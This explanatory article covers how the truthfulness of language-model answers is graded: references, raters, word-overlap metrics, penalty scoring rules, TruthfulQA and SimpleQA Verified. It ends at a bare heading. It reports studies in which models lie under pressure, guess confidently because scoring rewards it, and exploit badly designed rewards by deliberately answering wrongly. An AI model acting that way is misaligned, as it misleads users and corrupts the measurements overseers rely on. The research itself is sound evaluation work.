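# Measuring whether AI answers are true: references, raters and evidence

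## What it means to grade an answer for truth

In generative question answering, a language model answers questions in freely written text, from one word to several paragraphs long. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots have made this kind of question answering an everyday activity. Their replies read smoothly whether or not they are correct, so anyone who wants to know how often a model is right has to grade its answers. Grading an answer for truth means comparing it with a standard of correctness and giving a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train models and to choose between them, and researchers use them to judge whether models are becoming more reliable.

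### Why free answers are hard to mark

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response R belongs to A_Q, the set of correct answers to a question Q. If the set has one member, a program can simply compare strings. In mathematics the set may be infinite (1/2, 0.5, 2/4 and so on), but fixed rules can often recognise equivalent answers. A correct explanation in ordinary prose has more possible wordings than anyone could list, and fixed rules can't reliably recognise them. Examiners have long avoided this difficulty by using multiple choice, which puts one member of A_Q among a few wrong answers and so makes marking trivial.

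Multiple choice makes the model's task easier, because it only has to tell a right answer from some wrong ones and never has to produce the right one. To see how much easier this is, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each, where guessing gives 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it scored 83% with two options to choose from. Right and wrong options evidently differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues concede that a model that does see the question may ignore these cues, so the experiment shows only that the format makes such shortcuts possible. But people who ask a chatbot a question don't supply the options, so they rely on its ability to produce an answer, which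 multiple choice doesn't test.

### Truthful, honest, supported, informative

In everyday talk, calling an answer "good" or "reliable" conflates several properties. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), a paper on what standards society should set for statements by AI systems, gives the usual definitions of two of them. A model is truthful to the extent that it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest to the extent that it states only what it believes, where "belief" loosely means whatever the model internally represents as true. If a model's training text ends before an election, it may honestly but falsely name the old president as the current one.

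An answer can also be true but dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) takes an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true and Mary believes it, but she also went out with him last night, so her reply is plainly dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty requires more than saying what one believes. On their account, an honest act gives the other person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate. Whichever account is right, a grader who checks only for false statements will pass Mary's answer.

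Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI. They argue that a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever is useful to say, and may still state falsehoods out of negligence. Graders can also check truthfulness from outside, whereas to check honesty they need some way of finding out what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a factual question neutrally several times, treat a consistent reply as the model's belief, and then test whether the model contradicts it under pressure, for instance when told to write a misleading press statement. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). A single score for "truth" would have hidden this difference, though the models date from early 2025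 or before and a consistent reply is only a proxy for belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

Writers use "truthful" in different senses. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models defines it as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. A reader comparing two documents has to check which sense each one uses.

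In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) say that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. The source passage gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's date (November 1968) but not his age, and the claim counts as supported because the reader can do the subtraction. If the passage had misprinted his birth year as 1941, it would have supported the false claim that he was 27 instead of the true claim that he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and leave the quality of the source to a separate measurement.

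The last property is informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) include it in *TruthfulQA* because a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" to everything.

### The parts of a grading

Grading involves a question, an answer, a standard for what counts as correct, an evaluator who applies the standard, a verdict, and a rule for combining verdicts into a total score. Published results usually report the total score, which can change if any of the other parts changes.

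Before marking answers about horoscopes, an evaluator needs to know how the grading standard treats claims made within a framework such as astrology. Lin and colleagues mark "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because it holds only within astrology. Anthropic, addressing a different question about honesty, allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes the framework clear.

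The evaluator may be a person (a rater) or a program, often another language model (a grader). Neither has direct access to the truth, and this matters most when developers train a model on the verdicts. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. Its developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which the station does not record. One model might learn to report its best guess about the weather, and another might learn to predict what the developers would mark as correct. If the developers grade only the answers they can check, and grade them correctly, both models give the same answers to those questions and earn the same marks. The models may give different answers about sunshine, and nobody could tell which was right.

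Refusals show how much a model's score can depend on the verdict and the scoring rule. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as true. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of tools for detecting hallucinations (fluent but factually incorrect output), counts a refusal as an error. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) removes refusals before scoring. If a model responds to 100 questions with 60 true answers, 20 false answers and 20 refusals, it scores 80% under the first policy, 60% under the second and 75% under the third.

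### One answer under three standards

Most grading is based on a reference answer stored in advance, a human rater's judgement, or evidence retrieved for the purpose. An invented example shows how these standards differ. A user asks a chatbot about the Marrow Bridge, and it replies that the bridge opened in 1931, was designed by Ada Lindqvist, replaced a ferry, and was the longest in the country at the time. The first three claims are true and the fourth is false.

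The reference stored in a test is "It opened in 1931, to a design by Ada Lindqvist." A grader finds both facts in the answer and marks it correct. The answer's claims about the ferry and the record are not in the reference, so nobody checks them. The rater is a local man who remembers the ferry and has seen the date on a plaque. He thinks the county engineer designed the bridge, and the record sounds plausible to him. The evidence is the town's web page, which gives the date and the designer, promotes the record, and does not mention a ferry.

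| Claim | In fact | Stored reference | Rater | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | True | Matches | True | Supported |
| Designed by Lindqvist | True | Matches | False | Supported |
| Replaced a ferry | True | Not covered | True | Not supported |
| Longest in the country | False | Not covered | True | Supported |

The rater and the evidence check both give the answer three out of four, which is the correct total, but neither has found the false claim. In practice, studies often combine these standards. Xian and colleagues' raters had a reference answer beside each generated one, and other studies let raters search the web. Combining the standards removes some of these errors, but a rater who trusts the town's web page will now be wrong about the record and more confident in that judgment.

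Agreement is the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same verdict. Here the rater and the evidence check agree on two of the four claims, or 50%. But each accepts three quarters of the claims, and two evaluators who accepted claims at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divide by the largest value that difference could have. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the four claims about the bridge, kappa is (0.5 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about −0.33. Four claims are far too few to support a conclusion, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

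Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are supported. The chatbot's answer about the bridge has a precision of three quarters when checked against the town's web page. Factual recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. If those facts are the date, the designer and the bridge's closure in 2019, the chatbot's recall is two thirds, and checking only the claims it made would not reveal the omission. Both figures depend on how the evaluator divides the answer into claims, which is a separate problem.

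### Why counting shared words failed

For years the easiest way to apply a stored reference was to count the words it shared with the answer. The usual measure for long answers, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and scores its length against the lengths of the two texts. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1931", the false answer "The bridge opened in 1913" shares four words of five and scores 0.8, while the true answer "It was inaugurated two years after 1929" shares none and scores zero.

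*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that such accidents do not average out over paragraphs and thousands of questions. The paper's system topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It scored 24.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while human answers, scored against other people's answers to the same question, got 21.2. Yet volunteers comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Copying the question out five times, with no answer at all, scored 20.0, higher than two published systems that searched for documents before answering (16.1 and 18.5). The paper's system was supposed to draw on Wikipedia passages, but replacing these with random passages lowered its score only from 24.4 to 24.2.

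People can prefer a false answer, and the volunteers, mostly computer science students, said they often lacked the background to judge whether technical answers were correct. But the case against ROUGE-L doesn't depend on their judgments, because a measure that scores a repeated question above a real attempt at an answer cannot be measuring truth. Krishna and colleagues attribute the problem to long answers and open-ended questions. A question like "What causes traffic?" has many good answers with few words in common, and longer texts overlap more whatever they contain.

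*The Illusion of Progress* later measured the errors of two automatic grading methods against the labels of three annotators, who marked 200 short answers as correct or incorrect. One method was ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, with a cut-off of 0.3, and the other was a language model acting as judge. Both had a recall of 0.957, which is the share of the wrong answers that they flagged. Precision, the share of flagged answers that really were wrong, was 0.401 for ROUGE-L and 0.736 for the model. These ratios fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, of which each method flagged 67. The model would then have flagged 91 answers in all, and ROUGE-L 167, including 100 correct ones. Agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.723 for the model and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two methods conflicted, so an ordinary batch of answers may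 not show the same gap.

The mistakes also affected research that relied on the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, one method of detecting hallucinations scored 0.852 when ROUGE-L was used to identify wrong answers, but 0.584 when the model's judgments were used instead.

Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic formula did not at first solve the problem. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and found that no existing automatic measure predicted their choices. They recommended rating aspects such as factuality and completeness separately instead of giving one overall score. Word overlap is still somewhat informative when there are few correct ways to answer a question. Xian and colleagues found that ROUGE-L correlated with human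 ratings at 0.56 on closed factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, compared with 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions and −0.08 on open-ended ones from Yahoo! Answers.

Word overlap is still used, perhaps for that reason and certainly because it takes almost no computation. ROUGE was one of the main measures in LongEval, a shared task on answering scientific questions, according to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams.

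## What theory says about scoring rules

A scoring rule turns verdicts into a number, and if developers use that number to choose and train models, the rule also affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this effect to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after years of work on the problem. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

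### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention ("I don't know") both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average, so it scores higher on average than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

The formal version of this proof adds only that, if the list of plausible answers is finite and includes the right one, at least one answer must have a nonzero chance of being right. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the result, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

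The proof identifies the best policy for a model that maximises its expected score. Whether real models follow that policy depends on how companies build them. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by their benchmark scores. That is plausible, but they don't test how much this selection changes a model's behaviour.

### The price of a wrong answer

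The obvious remedy is to deduct L points for each wrong answer and leave abstentions at 0. A guess then earns q − L(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which gives a threshold of two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure. It also describes an equivalent rule that gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t produces the penalty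 version, so both rules rank models identically.

A small example shows how much the penalty matters. Out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 − 40 = 20 | 55 − 10 = 45 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 − 120 = −60 | 55 − 30 = 25 |

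Model A scores higher than Model B under ordinary accuracy and lower under both penalties. With a penalty of 3, A scores worse than if it had abstained on every question. The ranking flips at a penalty of one sixth, which corresponds to a threshold of about 14%. If the models differ only in that A guesses where B abstains, A's 35 extra answers include 5 right and 30 wrong, so about 14% of them are right. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 14% chance of being right should prefer B.

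Kalai and colleagues report a real pair much like this one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the original gap in accuracy evidently came from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess.

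### What the main benchmarks reward

To see how common right-or-wrong marking is, Kalai and colleagues read the rules of ten benchmarks in mid-2025. They took eight from two general leaderboards and added SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But an abstention there might earn only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors earns 5 or 6.

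The ten prominent benchmarks are not a random sample, and some have little to do with factual questions. SWE-bench tests coding, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The incentive is similar, though, because on SWE-bench a model scores zero whether it submits a failed patch or admits that it can't solve the problem. Exceptions outside the ten include a "net score" reported by Anthropic, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the Omniscience Index, which also deducts points for errors.

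Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has no calibration error but gives its users only false answers.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Candidates know the rule, but most earlier work on language models applied penalties without mentioning them in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points.

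A model that responds correctly to every such instruction has what the 2025 paper calls behavioural calibration. It answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise abstains. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.) The model never has to state a probability. An evaluator can test for behavioural calibration by changing the threshold and measuring how the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions change.

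In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, this method lowered accuracy for all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed many errors.

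Stating the penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the double-check. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the double-check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The researchers also report that, with stated rules, the double-check helped at every penalty, including zero, although at zero they changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

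### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the penalty for a given threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They argue that a stated penalty is at least fair to the model, even if it is picked at random. But the resulting ranking may still not be useful to someone with a different threshold. They also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could abstain when it should in tests that state a penalty and still guess in ordinary use.

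Hedged answers are also hard to score, because the rule allows only right, wrong and abstained. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday. If a grader counts hedges as abstentions, the model gets no credit for useful partial knowledge. If the grader counts them as right whenever they are true, the model can make its answers increasingly vague without penalty. Long answers raise a similar difficulty. The 2025 paper treats a response containing any falsehood as an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as an entirely invented one. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that degrees of error would be more natural.

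The most serious assumption is that the grader knows the truth. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction a of the wrong ones. It then accepts a guess with probability q + a(1 − q), and answering raises the model's expected score whenever this exceeds t. If a is 20%, a penalty meant to enforce a threshold of 75% enforces one of about 69%, and a penalty meant to enforce 50% enforces only 37.5%. Below an intended threshold of 20%, the model should always answer. Whether the model should answer therefore depends on its confidence that the grader will accept the answer, which may differ from its confidence that the answer is true. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If such mistakes are systematic, a model can earn points by learning which wrong answers the grader accepts.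 Where nobody knows the right answer, the formula can't be applied, and researchers have turned to methods such as peer prediction, which scores answers against one another.

### Training with different rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and training adjusts it towards the responses that earn the most reward. If the theory is right, changing the reward for abstaining should change how often the model abstains. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2. The last two columns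 give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

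The results fit the theory well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining makes abstaining pointless, and neither model abstained. Granite's collapse at 0.3 also fits. Before training it got 46.8% right when it had to answer, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0.3. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does better to abstain on everything than to answer everything. Qwen began at 67.5%, so answering everything would earn it 0.35. It kept answering, but selectively. Compared with the untrained model given the same five options, its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3% and its right answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain the collapse.

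The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, which left almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it to abstain before reinforcement learning, by replacing 30% of the answers in a set of training examples with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems but got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained. The version that never abstained scores higher even under the reward used to train the more cautious one.

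Each of these models learned one fixed attitude to risk. Training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states proved harder, and an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues produced a model that ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training method that compares several responses to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If half the responses are right and half wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the model can't learn from them how large the penalty was.

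He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated training. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their four-billion-parameter model increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%, so the model responded to the target but fell short of it at 90%. It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, about 5% of which it could answer. Its accuracy there was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It lost about half as many points to errors as that model did, which suggests that it abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were mostly wrong.

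Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence. A scoring rule for this is called proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The Brier score, which deducts (1 − c)² for a right answer given with confidence c and c² for a wrong one, is proper. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proper rule can still favor deliberate errors. A model that is 60% sure and says so loses 0.24 points on average, but it loses almost nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with confidence close to 0. Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive, since the honest reply then earns 0.36 on average. Tan and colleagues observed models exploiting badly designed rewards in this way on practical datasets. They also proved that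 combining Kalai's penalties over a range of thresholds always gives a rule under which a model can't raise its expected score by deliberately answering wrongly.

### How much of the problem is incentives?

Some errors arise before anyone marks anything. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that it will make errors even if every sentence of that text is true. They connect writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen plausible errors, half of each, and sort it with the model by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then:

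rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday that never appears in the training text, sorting right dates from wrong ones is no better than tossing a coin, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Under the bound, the model will then get nearly all such birthdays wrong if it states birthdays as often as its training text does. By a related result, if 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The bound doesn't account for all errors. Publications usually get many mentions, yet models are notorious for inventing references, which the 2026 paper attributes to the way models represent such facts.

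*Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal from December 2025, goes further and denies that incentives are the underlying cause of hallucination. It blames the transformer, the design behind most language models, which has to continue a text coherently even where its data are sparse. It argues that incentives affect only how the fault appears. But Jha and colleagues cut Qwen's wrong answers by more than half without changing its design. The remaining errors could still have a structural cause, though they don't show that the transformer is that cause.

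Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, offer a proof that hallucination is inevitable. They list all possible models and define the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. This shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it treats "I don't know" as a failure like any other. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and abstains on the rest. It can answer very few questions, but it never states a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues also include right-or-wrong grading among their four sources of hallucination.

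*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. The study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but what counts as an honest reply differs.

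## Tests that compare answers with a stored reference

The easiest way to judge thousands of answers is to write down the correct answers beforehand. The builders of a reference test collect questions, attach at least one reference answer to each, check some or all of them, and have a rater or a grader compare every new reply with the reference. Anyone who has the reference answers can then repeat the test on a new model. But the score depends on the builders' earlier choices, such as which questions they threw out and how closely a reply must match the reference.

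### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

In 2021 Lin and colleagues set out to measure what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in the text it learned from. OpenAI's GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the answer is 152,643). It had not learned enough arithmetic, and a larger model should do better. But a larger model may repeat misconceptions more often. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 replied that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

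The researchers wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories from law to proverbs. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, discarded the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question came with a set of true answers, a set of false ones and a source such as a Wikipedia page. The researchers also marked the models' answers by hand.

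The best model, the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so most of its true answers were uninformative. Within each model family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. But larger models did better on questions with the same sentence structure that did not involve misconceptions, which suggests that odd phrasing was not the main cause of their lower truthfulness.

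Two people outside the research team checked the references. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the researchers on 7% of them about which answer was true. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. The human baseline for the whole test, 94%, is therefore the score of one person working quickly, and the 6% marked false may include errors in the references as well as that person's mistakes. Lin and colleagues suspect that haste inflated both the 7% and the 6%. They also note that most gaps between models were larger than 6 or 7 points, so the uncertainty did not affect their main results.

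The same uncertainty matters much more once models score above 90%, because a lost point may then come from an error in the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the older tests that have become saturated, meaning that leading models score too well for the test to tell them apart. The shortcuts that Chandak and colleagues found are a separate weakness of the multiple-choice version.

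### SimpleQA and its repair

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test of what models know without looking anything up. Most of its questions concern obscure facts, such as the birthday of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim or the drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. Each question has at least two supporting web pages from different human raters.

Haas and colleagues, a team at Google, found many problems in the set, even though each answer had two sources. The set contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all answers were dates. Some supporting links were dead or irrelevant, and one led to an NFT, a digital collectible. The team suspects that badly designed incentives led raters to produce many similar questions. It cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages and tracked the score of one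 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, throughout.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
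| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all leading models get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The model is the same in every row. Repairing or removing doubtful references and adding ranges raised its score by 4.4 points, and discarding 73 easy questions then lowered it by 2.8 points.

The ranges replaced a rule that a number had to match the reference to its last significant figure. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and a grader rejected 2,111,532 under the old rule. Haas and colleagues now allow about 5% either way for very large quantities and about 1% for medium ones, and still require an exact match for small counts. The new rule is fairer to that answer, but it also accepts answers that are off by 100,000 visitors, even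 though the question asks for the exact number.

Graders also needed rules for hedged replies. Haas and colleagues had a grader mark the same replies ten times, then read those on which its verdicts varied most. Their revised instructions count a reply as an attempt only if it eventually commits to one answer, so a model can't succeed by naming several possibilities in the hope that one is right. A model that lists three possible names for Barack Obama's daughters without choosing has not attempted the question, and neither has one that answers "around 100k" when the figure is 120,000.

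### What the F1 score rewards

SimpleQA's main score combines two shares. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, its accuracy is c/n and its accuracy on attempted questions is c/m. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × (c/n) × (c/m) / (c/n + c/m) = 2c / (n + m)

In the shorter form, one more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if its chance of being right is q, an average of 2q to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the score on average whenever q is above half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 55.6%, gains from answering whenever its chance of being right is above about 28%, and a model with an F1 of 10% gains above 5%. F1 discourages wild guesses more than plain accuracy does, but the threshold is lowest for the lowest-scoring models and can never exceed 50%.

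Models with nearly the same F1 score can have very different error rates. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3, with 19.2% of the questions right, 16.3% wrong and the rest not attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, with 27.8% right and 69.1% wrong. A rule that deducts one point for each error would give Claude about 3 points per hundred questions and Gemini about −41.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in those results, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3 and OpenAI's o3 at 51.9, all without web search. With search, the scores were nearly perfect. The scores without search therefore measure what a model has stored from training, and a chatbot that can search the web should make far fewer errors on the same questions.

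### When the reference is wrong

Resolving conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%), some of which had wrong reference answers and others of which were ambiguous. The 12% does not estimate the error rate in the original SimpleQA, because in earlier steps the team had favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. A true answer is marked wrong when the reference is false, so choosing questions that models fail also selects for false references.

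Keeping only the questions a model misses can greatly increase the share with wrong references. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong references, and a model can correctly answer 90% of them. The model misses 97 of the 970 questions with correct references, and it is marked wrong on all 30 of the others if it never repeats a reference's error. If the test's builder keeps only these 127 questions, 24% will have wrong references, compared with 3% at the start. Haas and colleagues avoided making this problem worse at the end because they resolved the conflicts before they dropped the easiest questions.

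Wrong references also lower the score that a fully correct model can get. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97% on accuracy. If the scoring rule also deducts a point for each error, the model scores 94 out of 100, because it misses 3 points it should have earned and loses another 3 in penalties. Good models are affected most, since a model that would have missed those questions anyway loses nothing.

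The choice of hard questions can disadvantage particular models even if every reference is right. On average, models scored about the same on SimpleQA Verified as on the original, but scores fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. This may be because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closely related to the other two Claude models, were used to pick the hard questions. However, the predecessor of Gemini 2.5 Flash was also used, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by only 1.4 points.

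Tests are still corrected after release. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in AA-LCR-25, a small test of recall from long documents, and updated the model that grades it. The firm's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) warns that raw scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

### AA-Omniscience and its three figures

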